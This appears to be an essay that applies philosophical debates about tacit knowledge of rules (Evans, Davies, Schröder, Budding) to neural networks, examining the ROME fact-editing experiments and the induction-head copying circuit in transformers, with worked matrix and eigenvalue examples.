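The three patterns for coffee are all different, and none of the first four units is active in all of them. Yet the fifth unit is active for all three and inactive for tea. The coffee patterns share a physical property, a weighted total of at least 1, which determines how the fifth unit responds. If the network's later processing depends on the fifth unit, that unit is a common cause of everything the network then does about coffee.

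Davies could reply that the inputs reach the fifth unit by different routes. Cutting the connection from the berries unit would change how the network processes coffee on a tree, but not coffee in cups or cans. That is true, but it shows only that the network is not systematic all the way through, and it is still systematic from the fifth unit onwards. Whether a real network contains units like this depends on that network, and the general idea of distributed representation doesn't settle it.

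Researchers at the time could seldom check how a trained network worked. *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* reports McCloskey's (1991) argument that trained networks should not count as theories of human cognition if nobody can interpret them in detail. It adds that several methods for interpreting networks had since appeared, but that each worked only for particular kinds of network.

### Schröder and the look-up table

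In 1998 the philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, which is hard to accept. By that criterion, neither tacitly knows a rule, because neither has a strict common cause for the transitions that the rule covers.

A table with separate entries for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can gives no answer about coffee in a flask. A network may well give a sensible one, because its pattern for coffee in a flask overlaps with patterns it has already learned. Damage to a network's weights is also likely to affect several related answers, whereas deleting one entry from the table leaves the others intact. By Evans's tests of acquisition and loss, the network looks more like someone who knows a general rule than like someone with a list.

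Davies has a partial answer. He allowed that a network might approximately know a rule, which nobody would say of a table with wholly independent entries. But this answer needs a measure of approximation, such as what share of the transitions a given component helps to produce and how much it contributes to each. Without one, "approximately" only names the difference that Schröder thought the criterion had missed.

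Schröder proposed a modified version of causal systematicity, and linked it to the idea that one structure can be the basis of several dispositions. A diamond's crystal structure, for example, makes it both hard and transparent, with no separate part for each property. Similarly, one set of weights might dispose a network to follow both a rule about coffee and a rule about tea, without a separate component for either. Schröder also held that an implicit rule might be psychologically real even if it causes nothing on its own.

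This view makes it easier to credit networks with knowing rules, but it makes Quine's challenge harder to answer. Evans and Davies could separate two theories that fit the same behaviour, such as those with 20 and 21 axioms, by counting causes. If the whole set of weights can be the basis for any rule the network follows, both theories have an equally good basis. Anyone who holds this view needs another way to explain why one theory is real and the other isn't.

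### Explanations as claims of tacit knowledge

The question came up again in the 2020s in a practical field, explainable AI, which develops ways to explain why AI systems produce their outputs. Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, used Chomsky's notion of tacit knowledge to classify the field's methods.

One popular method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. If a system has refused someone a loan, LIME might show that a slightly higher income would have made the most difference. Lam regards such explanations as merely statistical. The simple model may fit the system's behaviour around that case, but so might many others. Quine raised much the same difficulty about grammars.

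Other methods look for components inside the system and interpret them. Lam argues that the resulting explanation expresses a rule and locates it in the system, which amounts to claiming that the system tacitly knows the rule. Lam concludes that only methods like those of Chris Olah, who is known for interpreting the parts of image-recognition networks, can establish such a claim.

This helps show what an explanation of a network commits its author to. But as Budding notes, Lam does not show that any network has tacit knowledge. A component can also fit a rule without being a common cause. It might be active in all the right cases but have no effect on the output, or it might be one of several components that do the same job in different cases.

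### Nearby vectors and edited facts

Budding argues that large language models can meet Davies's conditions if the one requiring syntactic structure is relaxed. She keeps semantic description and causal systematicity as they are, but thinks that syntactic structure, as Davies understood it, is too strict. Her version only requires the model to give inputs with similar meanings vectors that are close together, rather than an identical property, so that it can detect their similarity and process them through a shared mechanism.

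Budding bases this on embeddings. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A model trained on text picks up these similarities, so words such as "sofa" and "couch" end up with similar vectors. She cites studies that found that models' vectors reflect similarities of colour, word meaning and linguistic structure at various stages of processing. She describes the embedding layer as a "semantic categorizer" that groups similar inputs.

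Nearby vectors could still lead to separate mechanisms, so Budding also needs evidence of a common cause. She finds it in experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on the early language model GPT-J. They investigated where the model stored facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and whether they could change those facts.

Meng and colleagues corrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". Then they restored parts of the original activity until the right answer came back. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. They suggested that these MLPs store facts as pairs of keys and values. Here the key is the activity that represents the Eiffel Tower, and the value is the MLP's output, which carries information about the tower, including its location.

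To test this, they changed the value using their editing method, ROME, which adjusts the weights of one MLP so that the key at the last token of the name, "Tower", produces a value for a different city, such as Rome. The edited model gave the new city in answer to the original prompt, and often to other phrasings of it. The change also affected related statements. Budding gives the example of a model edited to place the tower in Berlin, which mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate when it described the walk to the tower.

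Meng and colleagues measured how often an edit carries over to other ways of expressing the same fact (generalisation) and how well it leaves other facts alone (specificity). An edit to a perfect causal common factor would score 100 per cent on both. It would change every answer about the location of the Eiffel Tower without changing any answer about the location of another landmark. The actual scores were high but imperfect, and Budding takes them as preliminary evidence that the stored pairs are causal common factors in Davies's sense.

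Budding gives several reasons for caution. Some edits may have missed the common factor. The factors may also overlap, because the same units can take part in several processes, so changing one fact could disturb or even erase others. A fact might be spread over several layers, or several layers might do the same job. GPT-J is also an old model, although she thinks it reasonable to expect that newer ones acquire tacit knowledge too.

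Hase and colleagues (2023) raised another difficulty when they repeated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing had identified. Budding concludes that causal tracing may not reliably locate the common factors. In her doctoral dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, she developed criteria for such experiments from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. She assessed two methods and found preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge.

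The result from Hase and colleagues may be more damaging than this suggests, because an edit can create a common cause where there was none. Suppose GPT-J had five separate ways of producing "Paris", one for each of five phrasings. An edit that pushed the model strongly towards "Rome" whenever "Eiffel Tower" appeared could override all five. The edit would then score well on both measures, even though the original answers had no common cause.

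The mathematics of the edit shows how this could happen. ROME stands for "rank-one model editing". A rank-one edit changes a weight matrix *W* by adding the product of two vectors, *u* and *m*. For an input with key *k*, the output changes from *Wk* to

*Wk* + (*m · k*) *u*.

So the edit adds the same vector, *u*, for every input, multiplied by a number, *m · k*, that depends on the key *k*. If *m · k* is close to 1 for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and close to 0 for everything else, the edit adds roughly *u* for all the prompts about the tower and almost nothing for other prompts. This is true whatever other routes the model had for producing "Paris".

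The experiments therefore support syntactic structure better than causal systematicity. They indicate that prompts about the tower share something a component can respond to, but they are weaker evidence that one component was already responsible for all the original answers. Showing that would require disabling the supposed common factor and checking whether the model stopped producing "Paris" for every phrasing of the prompt.

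### Can nearness replace a shared property?

The four-unit network shows a problem with relying on nearness. The patterns for coffee in a cup and tea in a cup differ in one unit, so the ordinary distance between them is 1. The patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can differ in two units, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. Distance alone would therefore group coffee in a cup with tea in a cup before coffee in a can. The fifth unit classifies the patterns correctly because its weights make some differences count for more than others.

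Something similar happens with real words. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors tend to be close together, but a model that treated them alike would make bad predictions about the weather. Nearness is also a matter of degree. One vector can be near a second, and the second near a third, when the first and third are far apart. So nearness by itself doesn't separate the inputs a rule covers from those it doesn't.

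Even a list could satisfy a condition of nearness. Suppose a machine stored a million sentences, each with its own vector and answer, and responded to any new sentence with the answer stored under the nearest vector. It would handle many paraphrases correctly. All its answers would depend on the same search procedure, but no single state would carry the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to all the sentences about the tower, because each stored sentence would have its own copy of the answer.

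Still, Budding is right that requiring identical patterns is too strict. Worn coins differ slightly in diameter but still fall through the same hole. Their diameters share a range, which is significant because of the sizes of the holes. Her condition would be better if it required inputs with the same meaning to produce patterns within a region, where some later component treats all patterns in that region alike. Davies's own condition arguably allows this already, since lying within such a region is a physical property that inputs can share.

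For rules about particular tokens, a transformer doesn't need the weaker condition. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, and it stays in the running vector unless a later layer cancels it. The running vectors for "coffee" in two sentences differ as wholes but have an identical part, which Smolensky's patterns for coffee did not need to have. This applies only to occurrences of the same token, so "coffee" and "Coffee" may have different embeddings, but it is the kind of sameness that matters for a rule such as copying.

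It also affects the evidence from edited facts. Budding's examples of different phrasings all contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so an edit may carry over from one to another mainly because they share those tokens, not because they are similar in meaning. A harder test would be to edit the tower's location and then ask about "the iron tower built for the 1889 World's Fair".

### What if every neuron had one job?

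Davies also thought that networks do not use separate parts for separate matters. Budding worries about the same kind of overlap in language models, where individual units, called neurons, often take part in several different processes.

But the argument from dimension shift would still stand even if every neuron represented only one thing. In Smolensky's example, every unit already does, with one representing hot liquid and another representing granules. Different units are active for coffee in different contexts, so no single unit represents it.

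A more direct test of Davies's argument would be to look for a neuron, or a small group of neurons, that is active for coffee in cups, in cans and on trees, and then switch it off. If the model's predictions went wrong in all three contexts, those predictions would have a common cause. If only the predictions about cups went wrong, this part of the network would be closer to a list of separate cases, even though the same neurons were active in all three contexts.

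## How the copying circuit works

The copying circuit is small enough for researchers to look for a common cause in the weights. Suppose a model's input is "The *Velvet Anvil* left port at dawn. The *Velvet*", with each word as one token. To predict "Anvil", the induction head at the second "Velvet" has to attend to the earlier "Anvil". A head computes the attention score between two positions using only the running vectors at those positions, and nothing in the embedding of "Anvil" indicates that "Velvet" came before it. A head in an earlier layer has to supply that information, which is why Olsson and colleagues found induction heads only in models with more than one layer.

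The circuit works in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it, and writes down which token it found there. The position of "Anvil" now carries a record that "Velvet" came before.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with the record at every position so far. The current "Velvet" matches the record at "Anvil", so the head attends to that position.
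3. The induction head copies the token at that position, "Anvil", into the current running vector in a form that raises its logit.

The previous-token head uses only the positions of tokens. Many models make this possible with rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to position, so that attention scores can depend on distance. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, a small open model, the fastest pair completes a turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million or so. The fastest pair's rotation makes neighbouring positions easy to tell apart.

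Two attention layers with one head each are enough for a transformer to learn the circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports training such a model, without MLPs, to predict an item's label from item-label pairs earlier in the sequence.

### The matching matrix and the copying matrix

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the arithmetic of attention so that one matrix describes where a head attends and another describes what it writes. If *x_i* is the running vector at position *i*, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the score is

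(W_Q *x_i*) · (W_K *x_j*) = *x_i*ᵀ W_QK *x_j*, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

With attention weights *A_ij* and a matrix W_V that produces the values, the head adds to the running vector at position *i*

sum over *j* of *A_ij* W_OV *x_j*, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

To see what this does to tokens, let *t_j* be a one-hot vector for the token at position *j*, which is a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix, W_E, gives the token's embedding. If the previous-token head attends only to the preceding position, and we ignore the other heads in its layer, the running vector becomes

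*x_j* = W_E *t_j* + W_OV(prev) W_E *t_(j−1)*.

This is the token's own embedding plus a record of its predecessor. Putting this expression into the induction head's score gives four terms, since either side of the comparison can use a token or its predecessor. The circuit relies on the term that compares the current token with the predecessor of the token at position *j*:

*t_i*ᵀ M *t_(j−1)*, where M = W_Eᵀ W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev) W_E.

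The matching matrix M has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For copying to work, its diagonal entries, which pair each token with itself, have to be larger than the rest.

The copying matrix is C = W_U W_OV(ind) W_E, where W_U converts running vectors into logits. Each column of C corresponds to one token and lists how much the head raises or lowers every logit when it attends to that token. A good copying matrix has large diagonal entries, because attending to a token should raise that token's own logit most.

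With a vocabulary of 50,000, each of these matrices has 2.5 billion entries, as many as a complete list of word pairs. But the model doesn't store the entries separately. The heads that Elhage and colleagues studied typically work with vectors of 64 numbers, so W_Q and W_K together contain fewer than 100,000 weights, and every entry in M depends on them. The relevant entry in M compares "velvet" with "velvet", whatever word comes next, and no entry links "velvet" to "anvil" as its successor.

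Composition means that a later head uses what an earlier head has written. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in Q-composition and K-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries or keys and so changes where that head attends. In V-composition, the output enters the values and changes what the later head moves. The copying circuit uses K-composition, because the record of the preceding token is part of the key.

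Elhage and colleagues measured K-composition between two heads as

‖W_QK(later) W_OV(earlier)‖ / (‖W_QK(later)‖ ‖W_OV(earlier)‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is high if the later head's keys draw on the part of the running vector where the earlier head writes. In their two-layer model they at first found substantial composition only between one previous-token head and the induction heads. They later discovered a bug in their software. The corrected figures still showed this link, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even in this small model, then, some induction heads had more to match on than a single preceding token.

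### A worked example with four words

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-layer version of the circuit with every weight written out. A simplified version is small enough to check by hand.

In a small example, the vocabulary has four words with one-hot embeddings: *velvet* is (1, 0, 0, 0), *anvil* is (0, 1, 0, 0), *salt* is (0, 0, 1, 0) and *pepper* is (0, 0, 0, 1). The running vector has eight entries. The first four hold the position's own token, and the previous-token head writes the preceding token into the other four. The matching matrix is 4 times the identity matrix, so a match scores 4 and anything else scores 0. The copying matrix is 5 times the identity matrix.

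In the text "salt velvet anvil pepper velvet", the current token at the fifth position is *velvet*. The induction head compares it with the record at each position, which holds the preceding token. The first position has no preceding token, so its record is blank.

| Position | Token | Record of preceding token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | salt | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 |
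| 2 | velvet | (0, 0, 1, 0) salt | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | anvil | (1, 0, 0, 0) velvet | 4 | 0.932 |
| 4 | pepper | (0, 1, 0, 0) anvil | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | velvet | (0, 0, 0, 1) pepper | 0 | 0.017 |

Softmax gives the third position a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4) = 54.6 / 58.6, or about 0.932, and each of the others a weight of 1 / 58.6. Each word's logit is 5 times the total weight on that word, which is 4.66 for *anvil*, 0.17 for *velvet*, which occurs twice, and 0.09 for each of the other two words. A second softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 97 per cent for *anvil* and about 1 per cent for each of the other words.

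If we replace *velvet* with *salt*, *anvil* with *pepper*, *salt* with *anvil* and *pepper* with *velvet*, the text becomes "anvil salt pepper velvet salt". The current token is now *salt*, as is the record at the third position, so the score there is again 4. Every attention weight is the same as before, and the model predicts *pepper* with a probability of 97 per cent, without any change to its own weights. The same would hold for any other reassignment of the four words, because multiples of the identity matrix act on every word in the same way.

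If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, every score is 0 and this small circuit spreads its attention evenly. Trained induction heads usually concentrate their attention instead. Elhage and colleagues found that when there is no match, the heads they studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and add nothing to the prediction.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that training can produce the example's identity matrices under certain conditions. They assume that the training data treat all tokens alike, so that relabelling them leaves the probability of every sequence pattern unchanged, and that the initial weights are equally neutral. Idealised training, in infinitely small steps, then preserves this symmetry. If the first layer already copies preceding tokens, each block of the matching matrix must have one value along its diagonal and a single value everywhere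 else. Such a block is a multiple of the identity plus a constant that softmax cancels.

Real text doesn't meet the first condition. "The" is far more common than "anvil" and has many more possible successors, so a language model might gain by matching some tokens more strongly than others. The proof explains why a single test of sameness is a natural result of training, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on English has one.

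### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

The matrix C has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues looked for one number, based on eigenvalues, that would show whether a matrix copies. A vector *v* is an eigenvector of C, with eigenvalue λ, if C*v* = λ*v*. Here *v* is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, if *v* contrasts plural words with singular ones, the head promotes plurals after attending to plurals.

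The test divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a random matrix, which tends to have as many negative eigenvalues as positive. Both matrices in the worked example score exactly 1. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. In the two-layer model, every induction head scored very high on both its copying matrix and its matching matrix.

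Elhage and colleagues considered whether this second result was circular, since they had chosen the heads for their strong K-composition. They argued that strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. Their software bug weakens this argument slightly, because the faulty measure responded most to overlap between what the previous-token head writes and what the induction head's query contains, and that overlap is close to matching itself. The positive eigenvalues were still informative, though, because the measure did not depend on sign, and a head that avoided matching tokens could have scored just as high.

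The test has a larger gap, which Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Positive eigenvalues show copying on average, and a matrix can have them while failing to copy particular tokens. Take a vocabulary of just *velvet* and *anvil*, and this copying matrix:

| | Attending to *velvet* | Attending to *anvil* |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of *velvet* | +4 | +3 |
| Change in logit of *anvil* | −2 | −1 |

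The head's matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it passes the eigenvalue test with a perfect score. Yet when the head attends to *anvil*, it makes *anvil* less likely and *velvet* more likely. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here 4 for *velvet* and −1 for *anvil*, so a large positive entry for one token can offset a negative entry for another. To check whether a head copies nearly every token, one also has to inspect the diagonal and compare each diagonal entry with the others in its column. Elhage and colleagues did look at the diagonals, which were mostly positive.

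A single score also doesn't show that real copying matrices can only approximate the identity. A head that works with 64 numbers has a copying matrix with at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, whereas the identity matrix for 50,000 tokens has 50,000. The approximation can still be good. If the head represents every token by a different vector of the same length, each token's vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector. But tokens with similar vectors have similar dot products, so the head promotes them as well. Elhage and colleagues saw this in one-layer models, whose copying heads promoted the attended token most and similar tokens somewhat less.

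### Finding induction heads with random tokens

Analysing weights is much harder in large models, where MLPs alter the running vector between attention layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

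They scored prefix matching and copying separately. For prefix matching, they drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, and repeated the sequence four times after a start token. The score is the head's average attention to the correct earlier positions. For copying, they took 25 random tokens and computed how much the head directly raised each logit. The copying score, which ranges from −1 to 1, depends on the attended token's share of the total increase. They averaged each score over ten sequences. In small models without MLPs, the prefix-matching score agreed well with the sum of the eigenvalues of the matching matrix, and the copying score agreed with the eigenvalue test.

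Researchers still use nearly the same procedure. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives the prefix-matching score as a formula. For a sequence of *N* random tokens that occurs twice after a start token, it is

PM = 1/(*N* − 1) × (sum of *a*(*t*, *t* − *N* + 1) for *t* from *N* + 1 to 2*N* − 1),

where *a*(*t*, *j*) is the attention from position *t* to position *j*. The same token occurred *N* positions before *t*, so *t* − *N* + 1 is the position just after it. There *N* is 50, and the score is an average over 40 sequences. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 16 sequences of 128 tokens and counts a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. The cut-off is a convention, and with a different one the count would change.

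A head can meet one half of the definition of an induction head and do poorly on the other. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attended to the words in the earlier languages that corresponded to the next word. The researchers suspected that later layers had to process its output further. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a probe measuring only where a head attends was worse at finding the training examples that strengthen induction heads than one that also took account of what the head writes.

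The definition concerns behaviour, so it also leaves open how a head finds the right position. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, a model from 2019, of a method that uses positions instead of records of preceding tokens. At the second "Velvet", an earlier head attends to the first "Velvet" and copies its position. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to "Anvil". This method, called Q-composition, requires the model to keep information about position in the running vector, which GPT-2 does but models with rotary encoding don't. Two models could therefore get the same scores on random tokens even if the first head supplies a token in one circuit and a position in the other.

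### The circuit in recent models

*What Survives the Reset* and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, both still describe the previous-token head and induction head that Elhage and colleagues found in 2021. The review adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs. Recent measurements come mostly from open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, not from the largest commercial ones.

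Heads that meet the full definition are rare. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed tests for both prefix matching and copying. Induction scores also differ between model families. Of the four compared in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Mistral had the highest average score and Qwen the lowest.

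SpiritLM, a model whose vocabulary includes units of speech as well as pieces of text, provides evidence that the circuit handles very different kinds of token. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports prefix-matching scores for random text, random speech and a mixture. High scores were distributed similarly across the heads in all three cases, though their strength varied. This suggests that the same heads compare both kinds of token, but doesn't prove it.

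Tests on random tokens show what a head can do, but not how much of its activity on ordinary text that accounts for. Oskin recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. About 60 per cent of it went to tokens that serve as default targets, such as the start token. Of the remainder, only 1.7 per cent went to the token that had followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. Most heads performed several operations, and the median head gave its main one less than a quarter of its attention. The 1.7 per cent figure doesn't measure the circuit's importance, because a small share of attention can strongly affect some predictions. But the results suggest that "induction head" often describes only one of the operations a head performs in a trained model.

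Oskin also used the weights of a 32-layer model to trace connections between its heads. Of 248 heads whose keys carried information from earlier heads, 167 drew most strongly on a head in the first two layers. Those early heads gave on average 49 per cent of their attention to the preceding token, compared with about 2 per cent for heads in general. K-composition with a previous-token head would produce this arrangement. Oskin inferred it from weights and attention without disabling any heads, which would be necessary to test causation.

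### Matching more than one token

The circuit in the worked example has no single word to copy when the current word has had two different successors. After "salt velvet anvil pepper velvet pepper salt velvet", it attends equally to *anvil* and to the *pepper* that followed *velvet*, since both have *velvet* as their record. A reader might favour *anvil*, because *salt* came before *velvet* that time and does so again at the end of the sequence.

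A circuit can take account of this if another first-layer head records the token two places back. The full construction by D'Angelo and colleagues has one such head for each of the last *k* tokens. The induction head then scores each position by adding β₁ if the most recent tokens match, β₂ if the tokens before them match, and so on. If β₁ and β₂ are both 4, *anvil* scores 8 and *pepper* scores 4. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so *anvil* gets e⁴, or about 55, times as much as *pepper*. With very large values of β, the circuit tallies only what followed complete matches. Smaller values let partial matches contribute, which helps when complete matches are rare or absent.

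D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer models on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, in which each token depended on the two before it. All the models, including an ordinary transformer with an MLP, developed heads that copy from one and two places back, followed by a head that spreads its attention over full and partial matches. On a task where the most recent token predicted the next token better, β₁ was larger than β₂ in the models whose matching matrices the researchers could inspect directly.

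The same tendency appears in Mistral-7B on ordinary prose. Oskin compared the attention each position received with the average for positions at the same distance. Positions after a one-token match received 1.7 times the average, those after a two-token match 3.8 times, and those after a match of three or more tokens 4.6 times. One head in the middle of the model gave 21 times the average after a one-token match, 176 times after a two-token match, and slightly less than that after longer matches.

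Some heads match words by category as well as by identity. Olsson and colleagues tested one on lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The first word was a month or a colour, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the combination of categories determined the number. At each colon, the head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination, even when the words were different. The same head also passed both tests on random tokens. Perhaps its weights compare whatever information earlier layers have written, which includes the category of ordinary words but is little more than identity for random tokens.

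Oskin found something similar in 16 heads of Mistral-7B that copy from earlier occurrences of the current word. When a word had occurred several times, these heads often copied from an occurrence other than the one preceded by the longest matching run of words. When they did this and predicted correctly, the word immediately before that occurrence didn't match in about four-fifths of cases. After "said the", for example, they copied "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. "The" had already occurred many times in the novel, and something other than the neighboring words led the heads to that occurrence.

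## Which rule the copying circuit mirrors

Evans's question about his language of a hundred sentences also applies to the copying circuit. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and at least four theories predict the same copying for every token.

One theory lists a separate axiom for every ordered pair of tokens. Its axiom for *velvet* and *anvil* is to promote *anvil* if the current token is *velvet* and *velvet* came immediately before *anvil* earlier in the text. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the list has 2,525,766,049 axioms.

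A token theory has two axioms for every token, or 100,514 in all. The matching axiom for *velvet* is to copy whatever followed *velvet* earlier if the current token is *velvet*. The copying axiom for *anvil* is to promote *anvil* if *anvil* is the token to copy.

A combining theory makes the instruction to copy a separate axiom. Its matching axiom for *velvet* only marks positions: if the current token is *velvet*, mark every position just after an earlier *velvet*. The copying axioms stay the same, and one extra axiom covers every token: copy whatever is at a marked position. This brings the total to 100,515 axioms. The extra axiom corresponds to the one that joins names to predicates in Davies's five per cent difference.

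A one-rule theory replaces all of these with a single axiom with two variables: for any tokens *x* and *y*, if the current token is *x* and *x* came immediately before *y* earlier in the text, promote *y*.

Under the mirror constraint, the four theories require different causes inside the model:

| Theory | Axioms | Common causes it requires |
|---|---|---|
| List | 2,525,766,049 | None, since each pair has its own cause |
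| Token theory | 100,514 | One for the 50,257 pairs that begin with *velvet*, one for the 50,257 pairs that end with *anvil*, and so on for every token |
| Combining theory | 100,515 | The same, plus one for all the pairs |
| One-rule theory | 1 | One for all the pairs, and none for the pairs of a particular token |

### How much two heads can hold

In GPT-2 small, the running vector has 768 numbers and each head works with 64. A head has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, each with 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights. That makes 196,608 weights per head, not counting some small constant terms.

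If the list were the right theory of the circuit, the circuit would need more than 2.5 billion separate causes, one for each pair. Its two heads together have 393,216 weights, or about one for every 6,400 pairs. A weight can take many values, so it might serve several pairs. But even if each of its 32 bits acted as a separate cause, there would be only about one bit for every 200 pairs.

The circuit's design is also evidence against the list. The circuit promotes *anvil* after *velvet* more strongly when *velvet* better matches a record of *velvet*, and when the head copies *anvil* more strongly. Four words form 16 pairs, but the circuit has only four matching strengths and four copying strengths for them. Weakening the match for *velvet* therefore weakens every pair that begins with *velvet*, whereas in a list "velvet anvil" could be weakened alone.

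The induction head could store information about particular pairs in one place. Its attention scores include a term that compares the current token with the token at the earlier position, in addition to comparing it with that position's record. This term could favour *anvil* whenever *velvet* is current. But it passes through only 64 numbers, so its matrix has a rank of at most 64, meaning that 64 rows can be scaled and added to produce all the others. A 50,257 × 50,257 matrix of rank 64 has about 6.4 million numbers that can vary freely, or 0.25% of its entries. It might hold information about some favoured pairs, but it could not set the entry for every pair independently.

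The token theory fails for a different reason. It gives each matching axiom its own instruction to copy, but a head copies every token by the same procedure, the weighted sum of values, whichever token produced the weights. So all the pairs share a cause that the token theory leaves out. Every attention head uses this procedure, even heads that copy nothing, so we learn little about copying by finding it.

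The remaining choice is between the combining theory and the one-rule theory. Size doesn't decide between them, because the combining theory needs about 100,000 token axioms and GPT-2 small's embedding matrix has 38.6 million numbers, or 768 for each token.

### Four points on a circle

The head's matching matrix can have a rank of at most 64. This rules out a matrix with a separate entry for each token's match with itself and zeros everywhere else, which would have a rank of 50,257. But the limit on rank may not be enough to show that the head uses one general test of sameness.

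This doesn't follow. The right entry only has to be the largest in its row for the head to attend to the right position. A matrix of rank 2 can achieve this for any one-to-one pairing of tokens if the embeddings can take any values.

In a small example, each token's embedding consists of two points on the unit circle. The head uses the "current point" when the token is the current one and the "record point" when the token appears in a record. The score is the dot product of the current token's current point and the recorded token's record point. It is 1 if the points coincide, 0 if they are a quarter-turn apart and −1 if they are opposite.

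| Token | Current point | Record point for copying | Record point for a scrambled pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *velvet* | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| *anvil* | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| *salt* | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| *pepper* | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

With the record points for copying, every token scores highest with itself. With the scrambled record points, *velvet* scores highest with *salt*, *salt* with *anvil*, *anvil* with *pepper* and *pepper* with *velvet*, so when *velvet* is current, the scrambled model copies whatever followed *salt*. Yet the head has the same weights in both cases. It only multiplies the current point from one embedding by the record point from the other. The embeddings contain the table of which token is paired with which.

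A circle would be too crowded for GPT-2's whole vocabulary. Neighbouring points would be less than a hundredth of a degree apart, and an exact match would score only about eight parts in a billion higher than the next-best match, a difference too small to register in 32-bit arithmetic. But a head has 64 dimensions. If each token gets a random direction in that space, the next-best match in the whole vocabulary typically scores only about half as much as an exact match. One head could therefore use an arbitrary table with a partner for every token.

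The model with two points per token conforms perfectly to the copying rule when each token's two points agree. But by the mirror constraint, the combining theory is the correct account of this model, because the two points for *velvet* agree independently of the two points for *salt*. Moving the record point for *velvet* would disrupt the matching of *velvet* without affecting *salt*.

If a head uses the same point in both roles, the one-rule theory is right about how it matches tokens. Every token matches itself because the head compares a point with itself. Moving the point for *velvet* changes both sides of the comparison equally, so *velvet* still matches itself. If someone added a new token at an unused point on the circle, the head would immediately match it correctly, which is the kind of evidence from acquisition that Evans had in mind.

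The eigenvalue test used by Elhage and colleagues doesn't distinguish these two heads. In the example, both have the same matching matrix, with eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0, so both get a perfect score. The difference appears in the product of the heads' own weights, W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev), without the embeddings. If the head uses a single point, this product has eigenvalues of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If it uses separate points, all four eigenvalues are 0, because the weights turn a record point into something to compare with a current point, and applying them twice gives zero. The same calculation on a trained model would help to show whether the test of sameness is in the heads or depends on agreements stored token by token.

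The worked example with *velvet* and *anvil* in the previous section is less general than it looked. Its matching matrix had a separate weight of 4 for each word. Someone could change the weight for *velvet* without affecting *salt*, so the combining theory is right about that model too. D'Angelo and colleagues explain why training would make the four weights equal, but this shared history does not mean that a shared cause operates when the model processes the four words.

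A head with 64 dimensions can't set aside one for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This rank argument shows that tokens must share the head's own weights, so token-by-token matching could only take place in the embeddings.

### Does each embedding count as an axiom?

Even a head that compares each point with itself depends on the embedding of every token. If GPT-2 lost its embedding for *velvet*, copying would fail for all 100,513 pairs that contain the word. Copying these pairs therefore has a common cause, but the one-rule theory has no axiom about *velvet*.

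The best reply is that an embedding identifies a token without determining what to do with it. Davies's reader Syst has to see a *b* before the rule for *b* can operate, but seeing the letter is not one of the 15 rules. Likewise, the embedding is part of the circuit's input, and the rule operates on that input. This reply would not work for a head that uses separate points, because its embeddings also determine which tokens match.

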